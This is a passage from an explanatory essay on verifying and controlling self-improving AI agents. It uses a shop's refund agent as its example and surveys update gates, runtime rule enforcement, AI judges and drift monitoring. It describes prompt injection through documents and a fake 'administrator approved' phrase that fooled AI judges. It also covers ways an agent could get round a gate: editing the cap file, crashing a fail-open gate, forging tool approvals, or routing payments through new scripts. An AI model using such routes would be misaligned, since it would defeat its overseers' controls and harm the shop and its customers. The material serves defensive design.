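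Moser and colleagues also wrote the two impossibility theorems and this positive result in Lean, so a computer has checked every step. The proofs are therefore correct, but Lean can't check whether the shop's measured score is a good substitute for the true one.

An agent that talks to customers is much harder to test exhaustively than a program with one input. Moser and colleagues extend the positive result to this case by assuming a fixed number of turns, a finite set of possible replies and exactly known probabilities for each reply. But ten possible customer replies at each of 20 turns would produce 10²⁰ conversations to check, and nobody knows the exact probabilities. A real gate therefore has to test a sample of conversations and accept some risk of error.

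### How chance errors add up

Suppose each test has a 5 percent chance of approving a worthless update. If 40 worthless updates come along and the tests are independent, the chance that the gate approves at least one is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

so a gate that is quite reliable on any single update will probably fail over the course of a year. In a simulation by Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, a gate adopted any change that looked better on a quick comparison of eight tasks. At one of two accuracy settings, 76.5 percent of 2,000 runs adopted at least one change that was no improvement within 40 rounds.

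Wu and colleagues deal with this by making each test stricter than the last. One of their schedules allows the k-th test an error probability of

0.05 / (k(k + 1))

which is 2.5 percent for the first test, 0.83 percent for the second, and about one in 202,000 for the hundredth. However many tests there are, these probabilities never add up to more than 5 percent. The chance that the gate ever approves a worthless update is therefore at most 5 percent, provided that every test really has the error rate it is supposed to have.

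Stricter tests need more test cases, but the number grows slowly. Suppose the shop wants a 90 percent chance of recognising an update that raises the score by two percentage points. By Wu and colleagues' formula, about 59,000 test cases are enough for the first update and about 126,000 for the hundredth.

Extra evidence isn't always available. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) studies gates that accept or reject each update using a fixed set of measurements on which safe and unsafe updates overlap. If the two groups form bell curves one standard deviation apart, a gate that accepts only one in a million unsafe updates will accept only about 87 in a million safe ones. This result depends heavily on the overlap. If the curves are five standard deviations apart, the same formula gives an acceptance rate of about 60 percent for safe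 updates, with the same limit on unsafe ones.

Wu and colleagues' guarantee applies only to the score that the shop declares at the start, so an agent can raise that score with every update while becoming less useful. The guarantee also requires that the agent can't edit the test or the record of past attempts.

### How the measured score can rise while the true score falls

Moser and colleagues use a benchmark with a time limit to show that an agent's measured score can rise with each update while its true score falls. The true score is the number of tasks, out of six, that the agent eventually solves, and the measured score is the number it solves within T steps. The original agent solves all six, but none within T steps. Each update makes it solve one more task immediately and give up on another.

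| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Not solved | Measured score | True score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate approves all three updates because each raises the measured score by one. Each approval is correct by that measure, but after the third update the agent solves half as many tasks as it did at the start.

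The shop could easily do this to itself. Suppose a test complaint counts as settled only if the agent resolves it within ten minutes. The original agent contacts the courier about every lost parcel and resolves all the cases the next day, so it scores zero. An updated agent sends a standard reply at once, which satisfies some customers and leaves others without a parcel or a refund. The agent only has to get better at what the test measures for this to happen, even if nobody attacks the gate and the update contains no copy of it. Similarly, models in Shao and colleagues' experiments got better at mathematics while refusing fewer harmful requests.

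The loss can also happen in a single update. The same gate would accept an update that solves one task immediately and fails the other five, because the measured score rises from 0 to 1 while the true score falls from 6 to 1. But every task solved in time is really solved, so the true score can never be lower than the measured one. The measured score is therefore a minimum for the shop's true performance, and each accepted update raises it. Customer ratings don't guarantee any minimum, since customers may give five stars for a refund they shouldn't have received.

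Moser and colleagues recommend a short test for each update and a much longer one occasionally. In the example, a test long enough to include the slow answers would give the four versions scores of 6, 5, 4 and 3. Running this test on the original and again after the third update would show that the agent had lost half its ability, and the shop could go back to the original.

A longer test still has a limit, however, and the same construction works with tasks that exceed it. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast an agent can drift if it finds out when the long tests take place.

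### Does lasting safety require a system that has stopped changing?

The shop may not need every update to improve the agent. It could let the quality of the agent's answers vary as long as the agent never breaks the specification. Gumbau Mezquita argues that even this weaker requirement is too much to ask of a system that keeps changing.

The argument describes self-modification as a fixed procedure Φ that takes the text of a program x and produces the text of its successor, Φ(x). A set P contains all the behaviours that count as safe. The theorem concerns whether x and Φ(x) are on the same side of the line, either both safe or both unsafe. No program can decide this for every x if three conditions hold:

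1. A program that never answers anything counts as unsafe.
2. If two programs behave identically, their successors also behave identically.
3. At least one safe program has an unsafe successor, and the successor of the program that never answers is also unsafe.

The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property that a program and its successor are either both safe or both unsafe. By the second condition, this property depends only on the program's behaviour. The program that never answers has the property, because both it and its successor are unsafe. The safe program in the third condition lacks it, because its successor is unsafe. Rice's theorem therefore applies, since some programs have the property and others don't.

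This theorem is correct. Gumbau Mezquita then infers that no algorithm, even one told that the current system is safe, can decide whether its successor will be safe, and concludes that lasting certification is possible only once all later versions of the system behave the same way.

The paper's example shows that the first inference fails. A program there is safe if it produces an output for every input, and its successor keeps the old output for input 0 but produces none for any other input, so no successor is safe. If we know that the current program is safe, we therefore also know that the next one won't be, and an algorithm could return "unsafe" every time. The original question was undecidable only because it included programs whose present safety was unknown.

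Some update procedures, but not all, are unpredictable in the way that Gumbau Mezquita describes. For example, Φ could treat the current program's answer to input 0 as the description of a computation, and turn that description into Pérez-Acle's script, which answers every customer if and only if the computation never ends. No algorithm can always predict whether such a successor will be safe, even if the current program is known to be safe.

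### A fixed filter around a changing system

The shop can choose a procedure that is easy to predict. Suppose it retrains the agent's network every week but leaves the gate on payments alone. If N(x) is the newly trained network and F is the gate, each successor has the form

Φ(x) = F applied to the output of N(x)

If F never releases a payment that breaks the €200 limit, no version of the agent can break it, however training changes the network. The shop has to prove this about F only once. The agent can keep learning new languages and handling new kinds of complaint indefinitely, so it still changes in substance. Melo and colleagues' judge, which replaces any unacceptable answer with a harmless one, is a filter of this kind.

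Gumbau Mezquita objects that Melo and colleagues' approach works only for one finite machine at a time. Boris Trakhtenbrot published a theorem in 1950 showing that no program can decide, for every requirement written in a standard logical language, whether it holds across all finite structures. But the theorem doesn't rule out proving a particular requirement for a particular design.

The persistence theorem doesn't cover the filter because the third condition fails. When every successor is behind F, no safe program has an unsafe successor. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges this in a later discussion of filters, writing that the impossibility "simply does not apply" if designers restrict the update procedure suitably, though the system then loses some capacity for self-improvement. Yet the paper concludes that only narrow AI can be certified safe forever. That is true only because it defines a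 general system as one whose self-modification is unrestricted. A system that can turn itself into anything can certainly turn itself into something unsafe, but this doesn't help the shop assess a very capable agent that can't edit its payment gate.

The other two conditions matter less. The first excludes all pure prohibitions, including the refund limit, because an agent that does nothing never violates them. This gap is easy to close, since the same proof works when the program that never answers and its successor both count as safe.

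The second condition fails for real neural networks. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, shows that two language models that give identical answers can diverge after a single step of ordinary training. For example, suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and outputs their product. The pairs (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) both give 1. If Adam, a common training method, lowers each weight by 0.1, the outputs become 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and 1.9 × 0.4 = 0.76. Kim also rescaled pairs of weight matrices in a model with 124 million weights. The model's performance hardly changed at first, but after further training it was clearly worse at predicting text than an unaltered copy.

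As it stands, Gumbau Mezquita's proof therefore doesn't cover such training. This isn't reassuring, because it means that even complete knowledge of a network's current behavior may not be enough to predict the effect of the next update. Without a filter, real agents also seem to meet the essential part of the third condition, because agents that pass a safety test often fail it after modifying themselves.

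As with any gate, the agent must not be able to modify the filter. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) states formally that a program that can rewrite any part of its own code can also rewrite a safety rule stored there.

*L3M*, a paper by Amazon researchers (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), describes a system they built in which agents write their own tools but can't give themselves new permissions. Each agent receives tokens for particular folders, websites and other resources, and a tool can't use a resource without the right token. The researchers proved in Lean that when one agent creates another, the new agent's permissions never exceed what its creator could grant. They also proved that the tools agents write can directly name only approved building blocks.

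However, Eisenach and colleagues say they have no safety theorem for a whole session. They argue that their separate checks fit together and have tested this, but they haven't proved it. The permissions may also be too generous. For example, an agent allowed to read a secret key and publish files can publish the key. L3M is good evidence that some guarantees can survive self-modification, but these guarantees cover what an agent can do, not whether it does the right thing.

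A proof about a filter is also no longer enough once the system around it changes, as when gift vouchers bypassed the payment gate. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends repeating the affected proofs and tests whenever a change alters their assumptions. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a project that repeated its automatic checks at every release of a self-improving system. The central rule, that no action may bypass the gate, held each time, but the checks used a simplified, finite model of the system.

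Gumbau Mezquita points out another gap, which is easier to close. A new version acts unchecked if it starts work before its check has finished. The shop can avoid this by leaving the old version in place until the check is complete.

### Who checks the checker?

Gumbau Mezquita argues that using one AI system to supervise another only moves the problem. To judge everything that a general AI system might do, the supervisor would have to be just as general. It would then need a supervisor of its own, and so on, so however many supervisors were added, the last one would be uncertified.

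The theorem behind this argument assumes that every supervisor can run any computation, modifies itself, and meets the three conditions of the persistence theorem. A supervisor that never changes doesn't satisfy these assumptions, so the tower can end with one. An ordinary laptop with enough memory can run any computation, so this ability doesn't make a system a general AI.

Gumbau Mezquita replies that a system can fool a weaker supervisor. The supervisor can observe only a finite number of responses, and some system will behave well in all of those cases and badly in every other. This is a sound objection to relying on tests alone. If the shop always replays the same 5,000 complaints, an agent could handle them perfectly and mistreat everyone else. But a supervisor may also read the program or check a proof about it. For example, a supervisor that reads a one-line program that prints 0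 for any input can tell what it does in infinitely many cases.

Checking a proof can be far easier than finding one. Lean relies on a small proof checker, and de Moura (2025), Lean's creator, notes that anyone who doesn't trust it can export a proof and use another checker, or write one. In November 2026, mathematicians had to check a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge had found the proof with Claude. According to 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), one independently written checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. That checker could never have found the proof, but it didn't need to be as capable as Claude to catch a mistake in it.

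People still had to check that the proof established the right statement, by comparing that statement with a definition experts had already examined. They also used several checkers because Lean's official one had contained errors. These difficulties are real, but they don't require an endless series of checks, each verifying the one before. The harder problem for AI supervision is that the supervised system has to supply a proof, and nobody knows how to state formally, let alone prove, that an agent will treat every customer fairly.

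The regress argument is more convincing when the supervisor is itself a neural network, like the Claude model that reviews changes to Anthropic's code. Each time engineers retrain such a reviewer, its earlier test results go out of date, just as the agent's do. Even if they froze the reviewer, they would have to retest it as the agent changed, because a reviewer that caught most of the agent's earlier mistakes may miss new kinds.

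## What can rules enforced at runtime guarantee?

A fixed gate on payments keeps working while the agent behind it changes, so the shop can make a fairly strong promise about a system that nobody fully understands. But the promise covers only payments that go through the gate, and only what the rule counts.

### How a gate handles an action

A language model can't pay anyone by itself. It writes a *tool call*, which contains the name of a program and the values to give it, such as an account number and an amount. A gate intercepts the call before ordinary software runs the program.

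*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language for writing a gate's rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In one example, the trigger is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a family member, and the response is to ask the user first. A rule can also end the task, run a different action that the rule's author chose in advance, or tell the model what was wrong and let it plan again. The shop could use a replacement action to message an employee instead of issuing an oversized refund.

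*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a gate that also checks how an action came about. FORGE suspends the tool call and waits until its record of earlier events is complete. It then identifies the tool and its values, the person the agent is working for, and the messages and documents that may have influenced the call. If any rule forbids the action, FORGE blocks it, even if another rule allows it. If no rule applies, FORGE follows the owner's chosen default. It either releases the call or tells the agent why it was refused.

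This history matters when an action is harmless in one context and dangerous in another. Suppose an agent reads a supplier's document containing a hidden instruction to send out company secrets, and then opens a confidential file. A FORGE rule can block any later email to an outside address if both the document and the file may have influenced the email. The same email could go out if the agent had read only the document.

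A daily cap shows how much depends on what a rule counts. Suppose no account may receive more than €100 from the agent in one day. The gate keeps a running total s for each account and each date, and it allows a payment of v only if

s + v ≤ 100

The agent pays €60 to an account, and the gate allows it because 0 + 60 is within the cap. Later that day, the agent tries to pay the same account another €50. The gate blocks this payment because 60 + 50 = 110, which is over the cap. The total stays at €60, so a payment of €40 would still go through.

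Now suppose the customer has two accounts and the agent pays €60 to each. The gate allows both payments because each account has its own total, so the customer receives €120. The gate has enforced its rule, but if the shop meant to limit what each person receives, it needs a total per person and a reliable record of who owns which account. Similarly, because the totals reset at midnight, the agent could pay an account €100 at 23:55 and another €100 at 00:05.

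### What a gate can and cannot enforce

In 2000, the computer scientist Fred Schneider showed that a monitor that watches a program and can only stop it can enforce only safety properties. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) works out what this means for AI agents, whose actions often can't be undone. Ray's gate must decide on each action before it takes effect. It must also be sound and complete, so it may never interfere with a sequence of actions that would have met the requirement.

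Ray proves that such a gate exists exactly when the requirement is a safety property and the gate's record of past actions is enough to determine whether the next action would cause a breach. The gate is then easy to build, because it only has to block every action that would cause a breach. A gate can enforce the daily cap if it stores the totals, but not if it stores only the previous payment.

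The requirement "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" shows why other requirements fail. Suppose the agent makes a payment and then looks up parcels forever. After each look-up, it could still send the confirmation next, so a complete gate allows every step, and the confirmation never comes. Blocking the payment would prevent this, but it would also stop an agent that would have sent the confirmation.

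A more powerful monitor could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived. Ray's gate can't do this, because a payment either goes out or doesn't. Ray shows that letting the gate replace actions can make it less wasteful, but this doesn't let it enforce any additional requirements.

The shop can often avoid the problem by requiring confirmation before payment. "No payment without an earlier confirmation" is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it by checking the record. A deadline is less useful here than in checking a log. "Every payment is confirmed within a day" is also a safety property, but while the gate can report that a confirmation is late, it can't stop time from passing or make the agent send one.

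Rice's theorem doesn't prevent any of this, because the gate doesn't have to predict what a program will do. But analysing the rules themselves can still be undecidable. For example, an engineer checking for mistakes might want to know whether a rulebook could ever block anything. Ray proves that no program can always answer this if the rules may use two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero, because two such counters are enough to imitate any computer.

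Daily caps are much easier to analyse because their totals only rise. Once a total has passed €100, its exact value no longer matters. All accounts also follow the same rule, so analysing one is enough, however many customers the shop has. Ray proves that a program can always answer the engineer's question for rules of this kind, though the program may take a long time in the worst case.

### When a condition needs judgement

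All these results assume that the facts the gate relies on are correct. A program can read the amount of a payment, but it can't reliably tell whether an email contains personal data. It can easily find a phone number, but a description like "the woman from the bakery who returned the blue coat" may identify a customer just as well. A gate that checks for something like this needs a judge, usually another AI model, to score each email, and blocks those that score above a threshold.

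The guarantee then holds only with some probability. A low threshold catches more violations but blocks more legitimate emails, and no way of using the same scores avoids this trade-off. Ray measured it by having 23 AI judges separate 35 malicious instructions from 97 legitimate ones. When Ray set the threshold for one judge, Gemma-2-9B, to keep misses below 10 percent, it missed about 1 percent of the malicious instructions but blocked 78 percent of the legitimate ones.

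When Ray required a miss rate of at most 5 percent, the method set every judge to block everything. The small sample explains this better than the quality of the judges does. Ray set each threshold on half of the data, which contained 17 or 18 malicious instructions, and the method needs at least 19 to certify 5 percent even if a judge catches them all. An organization with thousands of labelled emails could do better.

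An attacker can also influence the judge. Ray added a short phrase to the malicious instructions suggesting that an administrator had already approved them. At a fixed threshold, this raised the miss rates of eight of eleven judges by 20 to 60 percentage points. The phrase would not affect the €100 cap, because the gate doesn't read the agent's explanation for a payment.

### How blocking changes what the agent does next

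Before installing a gate, the shop might run it on last month's log and count the actions it would have blocked. This is easy, but the count can mislead because the log records only what the agent did when nothing stopped it.

Logs from before a gate is installed are not enough to predict how often a perfectly safe gate will have to intervene. Ray proves this with two small systems. Without a gate they behave identically, and the judge is equally accurate on both. After a block, one system ends its task safely and the other tries a new violation, so a perfectly safe gate has to intervene more often in the second system.

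Ray also ran a real agent through 949 attacks with and without a gate. A strict gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 by blocking 78 percent of the agent's calls, but the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed fell from 25.4 to 18.0 percent. A more lenient gate blocked 12 percent of calls and let 30 attacks succeed.

In another comparison of 389 cases, 29 attacks succeeded only without the lenient gate and 22 succeeded only with it. Ray takes these 22 as evidence that blocking one action can lead the agent to a harmful one later. Ordinary variation between runs may explain some of the 22. Either way, the shop can't estimate the gate's benefit by counting the bad actions in its log that the gate would have stopped. It has to run the agent with the gate on, preferably where payments aren't real.

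### What gates achieved in tests

A gate can help an agent do its job. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested this in *Reason Less, Verify More* using τ²-bench, a benchmark in which simulated customers ask a service agent for help and a program checks the final state of the database. The benchmark's airline tools carry out any properly formatted request, even one that the airline's policy forbids. With GPT-4o mini, 78 percent of failures left the database wrong without producing an error message.

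Reddy and colleagues put four hand-written gates in front of these tools. The share of successful attempts rose from 29.6 to 42.0 percent, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks that the agent solved on all five attempts rose from 8 to 26 percent. With the stronger model GPT-5.2, the success rate rose from 61.2 to 71.6 percent, though the researchers haven't repeated that test. When a gate blocked a forbidden cancellation, the agent could still find the right answer, whereas a cancellation that went through made the task fail.

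The gates varied greatly in accuracy. The cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, all correctly, while the baggage-charge gate blocked 42, only two of them correctly. A gate applies a wrong rule just as consistently as a right one. The gates brought no gain in a set of retail tasks, because the retail tools already rejected forbidden requests.

NOMOS, a gate from the company Corners, shows why a low violation rate needs closer examination. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) ran an airline agent based on Llama-3.3-70B 250 times without the gate. The agent made 413 database changes, of which 359 (86.9 percent) broke the airline's policy, according to a separate hand-written checklist. With the gate, 2 of 28 changes (7.1 percent) broke the policy, and the gate refused 250 attempts.

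With only 28 changes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 23 percent. Much of the improvement also came from the agent doing less. Its success rate still rose from 22.8 to 46.8 percent, presumably because the right response to many of these customers is to leave the booking alone. A retail test with another model, Gemma, gives clearer evidence that a gate can do more than reduce activity. Changes fell only from 611 to 582, but the share that broke the policy fell from 30.8 to 6.9 percent.

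About half of the violations that remained in retail concerned two parts of the policy for which NOMOS had no rule. One part governs where a refund may go. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how a rule can handle that case. In its example, a customer returns an order and insists on a refund to a PayPal account instead of the original credit card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to comply, although its instructions forbade this. The paper's system, Agent-C, checked the order's payment record and blocked the refund.

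Agent-C is designed to enforce rules about the order of actions, such as "confirm the customer's identity before opening the order". It translates the rules into logic, and a solver program checks each tool call while the model is still writing it. If the call would break a rule, Agent-C makes the model write another. On its customer-service benchmarks, the share of conforming behaviour rose from 77.4 to 100 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 percent with GPT-5. The agents also completed slightly more tasks, which is more informative than the conformance scores because a system that blocks every breach of its rules should score 100 percent on those rules.

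Runtime rules can block legitimate work when an agent's job is to act on what it reads. Yu and colleagues tested NOMOS on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in the material an agent works with. For a messaging agent, the rules allowed only people, channels and web addresses that the user had named. The attack success rate fell from 70.5 percent to zero, but the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed when there was no attack fell from 90.5 to 14.3 percent. To summarize an article that a colleague posted, for example, the agent has to open a link it found by reading. The rule blocks that link as it would an attacker's, because the user didn't name it.

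| Gate | Test | Tasks completed without the gate | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| NOMOS | Airline service, Llama-3.3-70B | 22.8% | 46.8% |
| Reddy and colleagues' four gates | Airline service, GPT-4o mini | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| FORGE | Airline service, average of three models | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Agent-C | Customer service, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| NOMOS | Retail service, Gemma | 52.4% | 50.2% |
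| AgentSpec | Safe household tasks for a robot | 58.6% | 54.3% |
| FORGE | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 83.7% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | AgentDojo messaging, Gemma | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the models and tasks differ, and Agent-C's figures count a task only if the agent followed the policy. But the gains come from customer service, where a forbidden change often makes the task fail anyway, and the large losses come from agents that must act on material written by strangers. The shop's agent does both kinds of work, since it pays refunds under a fixed policy and reads complaints that anyone can write.

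Checking rules at runtime is rarely too slow. NOMOS needed about three millionths of a second for a decision, and FORGE's median was below a thousandth of a second. The agent's search for another plan after a refusal takes longer.

That search often fails. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) reports that agents recovered from only about 5 to 21 percent of blocks. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), the gate in that study blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents kept finding other unsafe routes. These results conflict with the gains in airline service, and it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the models, the tasks or the gates' messages.

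Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and judged runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety on agents, but they found guarantees only for single steps or short sequences. They also gave seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest certainty rating, because each rested on one or two narrow studies. New tests could therefore change the success rates in the table a lot, though the guarantee on a single blocked payment doesn't depend on those rates.

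### Letting AI write the rules

Companies could use a model to turn their existing written policies into rules. Wang and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's o1 for a simulated household robot. The rules had a precision of 95.56 percent, which means that nearly everything they stopped was dangerous. Their recall was 70.96 percent, so they missed about three in ten dangerous cases. Rules the researchers wrote themselves stopped every dangerous task in the same benchmark, but the researchers had based them on detailed descriptions of its hazards.

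A rule that is too broad can cause failures, as can a missing one. Yu and colleagues used a model to extract rules from τ²-bench's retail policy, which requires the agent to establish a customer's identity before doing anything else. The model produced a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had done so, including the two tools that look up a customer's identity, so no conversation could have got past that step.

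NOMOS catches such mistakes by comparing each rule with a list of the tools and the values they accept. It repaired or rejected 29 of the 79 candidate airline rules for such mistakes. In a separate trial with all the checks switched off, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules could never have worked.

A rule can also run smoothly but enforce the wrong policy. A telephone company's policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue, the only time an agent should request it. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by running the rule on old conversations, where it would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in successful cases. This kind of test can't show how an agent will respond to being blocked, but it works well for finding a rule that blocks nearly everything.

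Rules that never block anything are harder to notice. One extracted rule forbade sending anything to an unknown recipient. It checked a field called "recipient", but the email tool's field was called "recipients", so the rule let every email through. Before the researchers fixed the problem, all 15 attacks that succeeded in the messaging test used a tool with this kind of mismatch.

When a gate can't find a fact it needs, the wording of the rule determines what happens. If the gate can't find the recipient of a payment, "Block the payment if the recipient is unknown" lets the payment through, while "Block the payment unless the recipient is known" stops it. Yu and colleagues prefer the second form for approvals and confirmations, because a missing fact then causes a refusal that somebody will notice.

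### What self-modification does to a gate

A gate can still work after the agent's model is replaced with a different one. Yu and colleagues compiled their ten airline rules once, using Gemma, then applied the same rules to an agent running on Llama, and the rules worked with both models.

This holds only for conditions that a program can look up. If the gate uses an AI judge to spot personal data, Ray's guarantee applies only if future violations resemble those in the old agent's emails, which the shop used to set the judge's threshold. A retrained agent may write differently. A new model may also handle refusals less well. When Reddy and colleagues moved their gates from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.2, the overall success rate rose, but performance fell on three tasks where the gates intervened. A gate that holds back new weights until they pass a test is likewise only as good as the test.

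Memory adds a risk that these experiments didn't cover. An agent that forgets each conversation has to rediscover any way around a rule, but one that stores its successes might record that the gate blocked a second payment to a customer's account and allowed one to a different account. It could then use the same route for every customer, even though no one told it to evade the cap.

New tools are a bigger problem, because Agent-C's formal model assumes a fixed set of tools and NOMOS attaches its rules to tools by name. When the shop's agent writes its script for gift vouchers, no rule applies to it, so whether the script can run depends on the gate's default.

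If the gate allows unlisted actions, the agent can use the script at once. This policy, called *default-allow*, is convenient and may be acceptable for tools that only read public information. But it protects less as the agent adds abilities, and the gate gives no warning when an action matches no rule.

*Default-deny*, which refuses unlisted actions, keeps the gate sound but also blocks harmless scripts until somebody approves them. An agent that writes five tools a day would soon create a backlog, and the employee reviewing it might start approving tools without reading them.

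Refusing an action can also cause harm outside a shop. In Wang and colleagues' driving tests, one car committed a traffic violation by stopping in the fast lane. For such a system, the rule needs a safe replacement action, which is the idea behind the verified backup controllers used in aviation.

The shop can shorten the queue by placing the gate at the systems its tools connect to. Suppose the agent writes a new script called "goodwill gesture" that sends money through the existing payment system. A rule attached to the name of the old payment tool would not cover it, but a rule at the payment system would count the money towards the €100 cap, whatever the script was called. Only scripts that need a new connection, such as one to the marketing system that issues vouchers, would then have to wait for approval.

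FORGE partly works this way, since it can intercept web requests as well as tool calls. However, Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover code that opens a network connection by a route they haven't connected to the gate. An agent that writes its own programs could use such a route by accident. The shop should therefore run those programs on an isolated machine whose only network connection goes through the gate.

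Runtime rules don't help if the agent can edit the gate that enforces them. Suppose the payment cap is stored in a settings file and the agent changes it from €100 to €1,000. No payment rule stops the edit, because editing a file isn't a payment. The gate then enforces the new cap and allows payments of €1,000. The agent needn't be malicious. It might raise the cap because it found that refunds fail less often with a higher limit. Palumbo and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't hold if the policy lets an agent change the policy or the monitor.

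An agent may also be able to disable a gate without editing it. Reddy and colleagues' gates allow a call whenever the gate crashes, because the researchers didn't want programming errors to block legitimate work. That was reasonable for an experiment, but in the shop, any script whose output crashed the gate could get a payment through. A gate on payments should therefore block the call if it crashes.

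The facts that the rules depend on need the same protection as the rules. The daily cap depends on the clock and the record of earlier payments, and an agent that could delete entries from that record could pay the same account twice. NOMOS accepts facts about a payment only from the user and from tool results, so an agent can't get a payment through by saying that the customer approved it. But an agent that writes its own tools could write one that returns a false approval, so the gate should accept results only from tools that the agent can't change.

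Outsiders can sometimes alter the facts a rule relies on, too. In Yu and colleagues' banking test, the gate allowed payments to anyone in the account's payment history. The researchers point out that an attacker could get into that history by sending the user a small payment, so a shop with such a rule should count only the accounts it has itself chosen to pay. In the test, the gate refused every payment to the attacker's own account, but in 11 of 140 attacks on the Llama agent, it let the agent send money to people the user already dealt with. One task only asked a question, and the agent still paid out $40,000 in four instalments.

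## Can monitoring and learned classifiers catch what the rules miss?

The banking agent's four payments, totalling $40,000, broke no rule because they all went to people the user already dealt with. But a statistical check could have flagged them by comparing them with the agent's usual behaviour, since an agent that only has to answer a question rarely makes four payments. Such checks don't require a list of possible failures in advance, though someone still has to choose what to measure and collect enough data.

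### What a clean record proves

Suppose the shop replays n complaints and its agent handles all of them correctly. If the agent really fails at a rate p and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 3,000 clean runs, the shop can say with 95 percent confidence that its agent fails less than 0.1 percent of the time. The exact number of runs is 2,995, according to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems. The runs also have to resemble real use, so 3,000 versions of the same parcel complaint wouldn't be enough.

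A failure rate of 0.1 percent may still be too high. At that rate, a shop with 10,000 conversations a month would have ten failures. Supporting a claimed failure rate of one in a million would take 3 million runs without a failure.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how quickly a clean test result weakens as evidence when failures become rarer. Suppose a developer wants to show that a new model does harm half as often as the old one, and the new model passes all 520 prompts in the AdvBench benchmark. If the old rate was 1 percent, this result is about 14 times as likely at half that rate as at the old rate. If the old rate was 0.1 percent, it is only 1.3 times as likely, which is almost no evidence that the new model is safer.

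Harder tests give more evidence that a model is safe than longer ones do. Kaur imagines an attack that succeeds 90 percent of the time against an unsafe model and 10 percent of the time against a safe one. One failure of that attack provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 harmless answers to ordinary prompts with a harm rate of 0.1 percent.

Strictly, the shop has to start counting again after each modification. An agent that changes every week and handles 1,000 conversations a week has at most 1,000 clean runs per version, which supports a bound of 0.3 percent on the failure rate. If it stores a memory after every conversation, each version gets a single run, and one clean run shows only that the failure rate is below 95 percent. If 3,000 clean runs are spread over many versions, the average failure rate in those runs was probably below 0.1 percent, but this puts no limit on the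 failure rate of the next version.

### Noticing a gradual change

A monitor can also look for changes in behaviour while the agent is working. One standard method is *CUSUM*, short for "cumulative sum", which dates from 1954. Suppose the agent handles 100 complaints a day and normally gives a refund for about 20 of them. The shop wants to know if this number rises to 24. It picks the value halfway between, 22, and calculates each day

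Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 22)

where xₜ is the number of refunds that day and S₀ = 0. The monitor raises an alarm when Sₜ reaches a threshold h.

Suppose the alarm threshold h is 16 and the agent gives 19, 25, 26, 21, 27 and 28 refunds on six successive days. The sum goes 0, 3, 7, 6, 11, 17, so the alarm goes off on the sixth day. A rule that allowed at most 30 refunds a day would have missed the rise. The monitor resets negative sums to zero because otherwise a few quiet months would build up a large negative total, which later increases would have to cancel before the alarm could go off.

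A low threshold catches a rise sooner but causes more false alarms. The figures below come from a standard approximation that treats the daily counts as a bell curve with a standard deviation of four refunds.

| Threshold h | Average days between false alarms | Average days to detect a rise from 20 to 24 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 40 | 4 |
| 12 | 120 | 6 |
| 16 | 340 | 8 |
| 20 | 940 | 10 |

Each extra two days of delay makes false alarms about three times rarer, which is a good tradeoff. The tradeoff is much worse for changes smaller than the one the shop planned for. A rise from 20 refunds to 21 stays below the reference value of 22, so the sum keeps falling back to zero, and with a threshold of 16 the alarm takes about 11 weeks on average to go off. *Many Steps into One* (2026) shows that in such cases the delay grows as a power of the time between false alarms.

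Better measurements shorten the delay. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) used CUSUM to detect when a language model starts making things up. With a score learned from data, it raised the alarm 11 to 13 tokens (words or parts of words) after the hallucination began, compared with 31 for a simpler detector with the same false-alarm rate. These delays cover only the cases it caught. Even a ten-token delay can be too long, because the reader may already have seen the false claim.

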